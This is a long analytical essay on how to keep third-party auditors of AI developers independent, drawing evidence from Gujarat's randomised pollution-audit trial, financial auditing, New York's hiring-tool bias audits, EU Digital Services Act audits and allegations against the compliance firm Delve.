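Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' claims. Cotra objects that these claims are too high-level and imprecise to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

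Publishing the evidence would also let other scientists judge the evaluators, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one. Cotra thinks that the Hugging Face report came close to this standard, even though METR did not publish its prompts or code, and that a careful reader would interpret the report about as well as Cotra did. Six weeks later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed but left out most of the evidence it had found most informative.

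## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence on independence

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Cotra hopes published evidence would make this harder. But much of the evidence in AI audits will stay confidential, so readers will have to rely on the auditor's independence. The best evidence on how to protect that independence comes from factories in western India.

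### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire and pay a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year randomised trial of a different system, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator. The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories. About half stayed in the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

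- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants in the usual system paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
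- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants in the usual system, whose auditors had not been told this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

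| System | Readings truly within the legal limit | Readings that auditors reported as within it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | about 56% | about 85% |
| Reformed | about 62% | about 67% |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The pattern of readings also suggests that some auditors in the usual system made up their numbers. Auditors in that system reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. Of these auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A reading in that range meets the limit without being suspiciously low. Under the reformed system, 39% of auditors' readings still fell in this range, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings, so some false reporting continued.

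In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more violations at plants in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

The plants in the reformed group then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their readings were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of it came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

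The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over.

### Which reform made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in the reformed group then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump in the usual system. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and something else could have changed that year.

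Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, because firms that earned the higher fee at some plants still filed less truthful reports at others, where nobody expected a check. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms reinforce each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and invent the numbers. If plants still chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would win customers even with repeat readings. Infrequent readings could still deter auditors, since one who filed ten false reports had an 89% chance that the colleges would check at least one.

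Gujarat's usual system had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Every audit team had to include members with relevant degrees and renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting, because the plant still chose the auditor and hardly anyone checked the results.

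### From factories to AI developers

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has the same conflict of interest. In every such market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. The six signatories of the White House accord will also hire their own auditors this December. But we can infer little about AI from the size of the effect in Gujarat. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports are nothing like invented readings, and evaluators with a public reputation have more to lose than an obscure firm selling cheap certificates.

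In Gujarat, two technicians using the same instruments on the same pipe should have got similar readings. Some AI audit work can also be checked by repeating it, such as a count of how many test prompts a biology safeguard blocked. Whether those prompts resemble a real attack is a matter of judgement, and a second auditor's opinion does not establish the right answer. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second opinion, they would have a reason to give the conventional answer and keep unusual concerns to themselves.

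Random assignment would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified audit firms and hundreds of similar plants that an auditor could visit for a day at a time. AI has few frontier developers and few evaluators with the skills to examine them, and learning how one company works can take months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where such learning is expensive. This would keep a developer from choosing its auditor, but would give the two time to become close.

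The plants cleaned up because a regulator read the audit reports and could punish violators. In the year before the trial, the regulator cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. The accord contains nothing comparable, so an honest audit might inform the public without changing what the developer does.

### What financial auditing adds

Companies have long chosen and paid their own financial auditors, and researchers have studied whether this affects audit quality. None of the studies below was a randomised trial, and their results are less clear than those from Gujarat.

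The evidence on who pays is strongest for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied two teams inside a single agency. The surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked for the same agency, a rule about who owns it would not have removed the difference.

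Auditors can also earn money by consulting for the companies they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, a year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Broader studies disagree about whether such fees usually do harm. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. American law has restricted consulting for audit clients since 2002. A similar restriction seems wise for AI, because an evaluator who helped a developer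 design its safeguard would have to report its own mistakes.

Long auditor tenure looks less harmful than many people assume. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and no more likely after many years. New auditors may miss things because they do not know the company, but companies with something to hide may also be more likely to change auditors. Three former chairmen of the US markets regulator supported compulsory auditor rotation in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

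Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, estimated what audit report each British company in a sample would have received if it had made the opposite decision about keeping or dismissing its auditor. The companies would have received unfavourable reports more often, which suggests that they chose their auditors partly for leniency. This finding is probably the most relevant to AI, because a developer can shop for a narrow scope and a convenient method as well as a lenient firm.

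### Rules for AI auditors, and what they cost

The voluntary AEF-1 standard makes independence one of its minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it can point to the same conditions when a developer offers poor terms, but the developer can go to an evaluator who has not adopted it.

Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, and standard terms of engagement that prevent auditor shopping. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The table adds rules from Illinois, Gujarat and financial auditing.

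| Rule | Pressure it counters | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose financial ties | Interests that readers do not know about | The ties remain, and readers must guess how much they matter |
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job, or loyalty to former colleagues | Fewer experts, with less recent knowledge |
| Limit on revenue from one client | Fear of losing a large customer | Favours big firms over specialists |
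| Fee that does not depend on the result | A reward for passing the client | The auditor may still hope for next year's contract |
| No design work for the same client | Reluctance to criticise one's own work | The people who know the system best cannot audit it |
| Standard terms | Shopping for a narrow scope or a veto | A poor fit for unusual systems |
| Assigned auditors | Shopping for a lenient firm | Somebody must match skills to systems, and could be lobbied |
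| Payment from a common fund | Dependence on the client | Somebody must collect the money and control it |

The limit on revenue would be especially hard to meet in a market with so few customers. The international code of ethics for accountants sets a warning level of 15% for the share of a firm's fees that comes from a single listed client. An evaluator that worked only for the accord's six signatories, in equal shares, would get about 17% of its revenue from each. It could get below 15% by taking on many smaller clients, but its scarce experts would then spend less time on the most powerful models.

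Tech Policy Press published a plan for an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would jointly pay into. According to the plan, donations are too unpredictable and too small to support the field. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. No single developer could then stop an evaluator's pay over an unfavorable report. But the Forum represents the developers, so if it also chose the evaluators, the industry would still be choosing who evaluates it. In the Gujarat trial, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves, so the trial does not show that an industry-controlled fund would work as well.

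Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows how far practice is from these proposals. The Decoder reports that in June Anthropic proposed a law requiring the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that developers could not shop for a favorable one. In September it appointed Accenture, the largest user of Claude Code, as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. When it announced the appointment, Anthropic acknowledged that the money ought to come from a common fund or the government, but neither source exists yet.

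Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so it would easily pass a limit on revenue from one client. But a firm that uses Claude Code on such a scale has a stake in Anthropic's success, and a damning report could embarrass it in front of its own customers. Most of the rules in the table deal with money that flows from the developer to the auditor, so they would miss this conflict, though disclosure would at least reveal it.

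### Shares, job offers and friendships

Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for a developer, and some still own its shares. Suppose a former employee with $2 million in shares joins the audit of the developer's biology safeguard. If a bad report lowered the share price by 5%, they would lose $100,000. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine, which is one of the easier rules to defend. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so an expert may be unable to remove the conflict even if they want to. An audit team could still interview the expert as a witness and leave the conclusion to others.

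The hope of a future job is harder to deal with because nobody has to declare it. An evaluator in their twenties may reasonably expect to earn far more working for a developer, and the people they examine could later hire them. They might soften a finding without realizing it. The same hope could also make them thorough, if developers like to hire people who find real faults.

A cooling-off period of a year or two would weaken the temptation, but it would burden evaluators most. A talented researcher might go straight to a leading laboratory if taking an audit job meant being barred from one for two years. A developer's former engineer would have to wait before becoming an auditor, and knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly. The strictest rules therefore make most sense for the people who lead an audit and sign its conclusion. For the rest of the team, disclosure and a second reviewer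 may be enough. METR took this approach in November with the team member who had declined a job at Anthropic.

Friendships between auditors and the people they audit are the hardest conflict of interest to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. This is an opinion piece and does not show that friendship changed any of METR's findings. METR's reviews have been more critical than one would expect from an evaluator that had lost the ability to criticise, but they cannot show what an evaluator without these ties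 would have written.

METR took no payment for its November study, but it belongs to the same small community as the developers. Accenture comes from outside that community but shares large commercial interests with Anthropic. Auditors with neither kind of tie may be rare for some years, because people learn about frontier models mainly by working with or near the companies that build them.

### Evaluators inside the company

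On 12 September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this immediately and promised its evaluators the same access as its own risk teams and the right to publish without its editorial control.

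Amodei's reason is that Anthropic's safety reports may be incomplete. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes the admission that, although the reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An outsider who reads only those reports cannot discover what the company left out, but one who sits in its meetings might.

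The main objection is that evaluators who sit in those meetings will come to see things as the company does. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

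Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside large banks. But that precedent also supports the objection. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. Beim found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks and that some had adopted the banks' point of view. These supervisors were public employees with legal powers, and the banks could not remove them, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, according to Gyges.

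The counterargument is that evaluators who keep their distance will miss too much. Apollo Research cites the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which arose too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it. Apollo promotes itself as an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if developers accept this argument, but its point about timing is correct. Chiodo wants auditors to have frequent, frank conversations with staff over many months, and they probably couldn't do that without getting to know some of the people they audit.

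Closeness to the developer helps an auditor collect evidence but is most harmful when the auditor judges it. An audit firm could therefore have one team work inside the company and record what it finds, while colleagues who never go to the office decide whether the evidence supports the developer's claim. The firm could also replace some of the inside team each year, so that newcomers learn from those who stay. The developer would have to give more people security clearance, and the outside team would still depend on what the inside team chose to record. No one has tested such a division in AI audits.

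Contract terms matter as much to an auditor's independence as where the auditor sits. Under the older terms, Anthropic could veto METR's October review of its risk report. After the company's comments, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved a point of methodology, but changed none of their conclusions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the new arrangement drops the veto. Anthropic can still remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but Krywko reports that it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards expects redaction decisions to remain political and commercial. A neutral person with access to the full text could settle disputes about particular passages, at little cost compared with the audit.

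EconoTimes reports that METR's evaluators also rely on Anthropic for equipment and workspace. This is sensible for security, but a company could delay an awkward inquiry by approving access requests slowly. A public log of refused and delayed requests would make that tactic easier to notice.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for future legislation. A law could stop developers from removing their evaluators, which would answer part of Gyges's objection. It would not prevent social capture, and much would depend on whether the law let developers choose their evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down.

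### Private firms and public bodies

Government auditors would not need a developer's fees or fear losing its contract. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on audit regimes in nine industries to suggest how to divide the work between public bodies and private firms. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, because the information is sensitive and mistakes could have serious consequences. Private firms could handle governance audits, security audits and black-box tests under public oversight. Accountants and security companies already do similar work in other industries.

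Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff to audit AI, as in nuclear safety, and governments may struggle to recruit them. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may also pressure its auditors to be lenient. Where access depends on a voluntary agreement, as it mostly does now, a public institute has some of the same reasons as a private evaluator to stay on good terms with the developer.

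Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because people thought the state's own inspections had failed, but the private audits failed too. The trial combined private auditors with independent repeat readings and a public regulator that could impose penalties. A similar arrangement for the biology safeguard might have a private team carry out the full audit while a public institute repeats a random part of its tests and interviews. The institute would need far fewer specialists than if it did the whole audit itself, but it would need a legal right to enter the company.

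### Who gains from stricter rules

Audit firms have an interest in how legislators write these rules. Desai, whose firm sells accredited AI assessments, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai's article discloses the firm's interest, and also praises a new commercial product that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Compulsory audits would create demand for such services, and strict entry requirements would keep out cheaper competitors.

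Nonprofit evaluators have an interest too. Staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions helped write Brundage and colleagues' proposal, although the paper does not represent their employers' views. This overlap is hard to avoid because the people who know most about auditing are usually auditors.

One way to judge a proposed rule is by how much it would burden the people who propose it. Qualification and accreditation requirements burden established auditors little, and Gujarat's certified auditors filed false reports for years. Unannounced repeat checks and pay that falls with inaccuracy burden auditors much more, and the only randomised evidence in favour of reform comes from a package that included both. Desai's request for independent quality review is more persuasive than the request for accreditation because it would place some of the same burden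 on firms like Desai's.

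## The record of compulsory audits and compliance certificates

Gujarat's auditors measured air and water pollution. Since 2023, New York City and the European Union have also required independent audits of some digital systems. Many software companies cannot win a contract without showing the customer an outside security report. There is now some evidence of how well these checks work.

An audit can fail because of weak criteria or weak checking, and the two need different remedies. With weak criteria, even a careful auditor can miss a fault because the standard is too low or measures the wrong thing. With weak checking, the standard is good enough to catch the fault, but the auditor doesn't apply it thoroughly. Suppose a developer's biology safeguard passes an audit because the test prompts are too easy. A more diligent auditor using the same prompts would pass it too. If it passes because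 the auditor never ran the test, a stricter threshold will not help.

### What New York's bias audits calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or selects job applicants. An employer that relies heavily on such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the city as the first place in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

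The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (selection rate of the most selected group).

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking it.

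Many tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic AI, which later produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

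The city also lets auditors pool data from several employers and many kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that a pooled ratio can differ from the ratios for individual positions, a distinction missing from the official guidance. An invented example shows how large the difference can be:

| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
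| Warehouse | 36 of 60 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Engineering | 6 of 40 (15%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 0.75 |
| Both, pooled | 42 of 100 (42%) | 44 of 100 (44%) | 0.95 |

The tool disadvantages women in both jobs, but the pooled ratio looks acceptable because more women applied for the job that is easier to get. An auditor who reported 0.95 would have calculated correctly and followed the rules.

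Missing data can matter even more. In 83% of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. To see how much this could change the results, they assumed that all *x* unknown applicants belonged to a single group. The group's true selection rate must then lie between

selected / (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*).

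If the example with 100 men and 100 women had 50 further applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Among the published ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate such a range, 70% could have been below 0.8. They concede that the assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

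These are mostly faults in the criteria, but some of the checking was also poor. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. This should be impossible because the denominator is the selection rate of the most selected group, but auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

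### How few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a dedicated job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool has too little influence on hiring for the law to apply. Two employers could use identical software but give it different weight, so that only one of them needs an audit. Outsiders cannot tell a lawful absence from an unlawful one, which is the situation the study's title refers to. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

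The audits that employers did publish looked favorable, with only nine of the study's 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, using a larger and later collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits, which contain many ratios each. Reports in the smaller study had about 30. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one that did.

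Employers may also have withheld bad results. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio could help someone suing for discrimination, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. An employer's lawyer might reasonably prefer to risk the fine, especially if enforcement is unlikely.

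The State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, criticised the city's handling of complaints and its difficulty in identifying employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports that the city had received two complaints and had found one problem among the 32 companies it checked, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. It also reports that only three of the staff's 12 test calls reached the right place.

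A city that relies on complaints will receive few from applicants who do not know that software rejected them. New York has promised improvements, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises companies to expect stricter enforcement. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but those audits would still use the same ratios.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

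The EU's Digital Services Act has much more demanding criteria. Very large online platforms and search engines must identify the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to elections, public health or children, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. An independent auditor must assess their compliance every year. As written, this comes closer to auditing whether safety measures are adequate than anything now in force for frontier AI in the United States.

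The auditor must reach reasonable assurance. The EU's rules for these audits, as reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, define this term much as financial auditors do. FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X in the first round, defined it more loosely in X's *Independent Audit* (2024), as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. The audits' overall opinions look surprisingly harsh. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Compact, 2026) reports that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, and that 19 of the 21 platforms that published second-round audits received a negative overall opinion.

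A single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. Google (2025) objected that its services received negative opinions although its auditor had found them compliant with 94% of the audited duties. Google has an obvious interest in this argument, but an overall opinion that is negative for nearly every platform does not help readers tell careful platforms from careless ones. KPMG (2026) calculates that negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%.

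Many of the positive conclusions are based on little evidence. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports and found that EY had usually copied the text of the law as its audit criterion and added the platform's own definition of any vague term. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook had defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. It would suspend a user for "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then for just 24 hours in the country concerned. Holznagel found no case in which EY had told Meta that a definition was too weak.

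EY's audit under a demanding law therefore became closer to an adherence audit against Meta's own standards. The same could happen under an AI safety law that requires "adequate" safeguards if auditors let developers define "adequate".

The testing was limited too. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt of users' reports of illegal content. It could have sent hundreds of reports through different routes and watched what happened. For YouTube's assessment of systemic risks, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons for the scores, but apparently did not make its own estimate of the risks. It also declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of the platform's algorithms, although the risks that worry legislators most come from the algorithms that choose what people see. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers.

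Albert found the same preference for procedure in the auditors' recommendations. Platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. Three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when an assessment is needed, but did not say whether a particular feature should already have had one. To judge that, they would have needed their own view of which features are risky enough to require an assessment.

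Auditors also applied the same duty differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how they had checked eight platforms' rules on disclosing paid promotions by influencers. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty inconsistently and some tested it more rigorously than others. A reader who saw only the positive conclusions would have no reason to suspect these differences.

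These auditors were cautious because the law was new and nobody had established benchmarks. Choosing a threshold could have exposed them to a dispute with their client or with the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms. These reasons do not make their conclusions more informative. An auditor without a defensible standard could have said so and withheld the positive conclusion.

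### Two auditors and the Commission on the same duties

The Commission's decision against X allows a rare comparison between auditors' opinions and a regulator's findings. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching three duties, its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) and *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (European Audiovisual Observatory) summarise the findings. FTI had audited the same duties in 2024. The accounting firm BDO replaced FTI for the audit published as *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025).

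| Duty | FTI, August 2024 | BDO, August 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to deceive users through design | Negative: no established process for spotting manipulative designs | No conclusion | Breach: the paid blue checkmark deceives users |
| To keep a public archive of advertisements | Positive on one part, positive with comments on two | No conclusion | Breach: too opaque and not reliably accessible |
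| To give researchers access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach: X put obstacles in researchers' way |

FTI agreed with the Commission on only one of the three duties, but it faulted X's process for checking designs, while the Commission faulted a particular design. FTI noticed part of the problem with the advertising archive, remarking that users might find it impractical to search, but still judged that X had met that duty.

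FTI also had a warning about six weeks before it finished, when the Commission issued preliminary findings against X on 12 July 2024, according to European Interest's *Digital Services Act*. But the Commission took two years over its formal case, which it opened in December 2023, while FTI audited X against the whole Act in about five months. The two may also have examined different periods, and a court could still disagree with the Commission. Three duties at one company are far too few to estimate how often auditors are wrong.

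FTI's report also contains an error. Its table of conclusions lists the duty to confirm receipt of a user's report twice, first with a negative conclusion and then with a positive one. The auditors presumably pasted the wrong text beside one of the entries. Anyone reading the table could have caught this, but nobody did before X published the report.

Even so, Holznagel and Albert both consider FTI's audit better than most. FTI was the only firm in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. For example, X had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI found that X had treated this policy only as a safeguard and had not assessed whether it also created risks. The Commission was still investigating X's compliance with its systemic-risk duties when it fined the company, so its decision did not settle whether FTI was right.

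X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO. Among the 19 platforms with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises its members to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is investigating a duty, because the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Four other platforms had received such disclaimers in the first round.

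Albert suspects that X chose BDO because it could expect BDO to withhold its opinions. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Holznagel sees no legal basis for withholding opinions, and the practice is hard to defend on practical grounds too. A regulator's suspicion is a good reason for an auditor to look more closely, and if the auditor learns that the regulator has different evidence, the auditor can say so in the report.

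BDO's overall opinion on X was "negative", but only because it could not assess the ten duties under investigation. Of the 75 duties it listed, 51 received a positive conclusion, some with comments. Nothing had happened to test another 14, so BDO looked only at how X had designed its processes. The overall opinion was "negative" in both years, so a reader who saw only that word would not know that FTI had found breaches and BDO had found none.

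### The allegations against Delve

Many software companies need a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate to do business, even where no law requires either. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses how a company protects its customers' data. ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security. Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that it promised would get companies through these audits in days instead of months.

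In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company Delve produced false evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and sent clients to "certification mills" that signed whatever they received. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. The writer claimed to have worked for a former client of Delve and to have learned of the leak from an email in December, according to AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*, which retells a TechCrunch report.

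Delve denies the allegations. It called the article "misleading" and said it contained inaccurate claims. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Infinity Compliance quotes Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, as calling the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated". The accounts conflict on whether the AI company Lovable was a client. Inc. lists it among the clients leaving Delve, while Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it was not a customer.

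Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* also reports that Y Combinator, an investment firm that had backed Delve, later cut ties with it, and WeMoral mentions a class action. Neither event shows that the allegations are true, since an investor may leave to protect its reputation and anyone can file a lawsuit. None of these accounts cites a ruling by a court or regulator, or a disciplinary decision by the accounting profession, whose American professional body sets the SOC 2 criteria.

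The number 493 is striking, but Delve's explanation could account for part of it. Accountants do use standard wording, and a shared typing error shows that somebody copied text but doesn't show that nobody tested the controls. The more serious allegation is that the conclusions existed before the auditors had seen any evidence. The auditors' working papers and the dates on the original files could help settle that.

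If the allegation is true, no checking took place, so even excellent SOC 2 criteria would have made no difference. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal consequences. Those companies would also have had difficulty noticing the copying, because it becomes obvious only to someone who can compare hundreds of reports, and a customer who receives one SOC 2 report has nothing to compare it with.

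Gerchick and colleagues found a milder version of this in New York. Several employers, including the airline JetBlue and the drug company Pfizer, had published audits of the same vendor's hiring tools with many identical results. There may be an innocent explanation, such as pooled data, but someone who read only one of the reports could not have known about the overlap. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the enforcing agency collect every audit in a public archive. Confidentiality would make a public archive of AI safety audits difficult, but a regulator could keep a private one and check it for copied passages.

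### Faults that audits prevented

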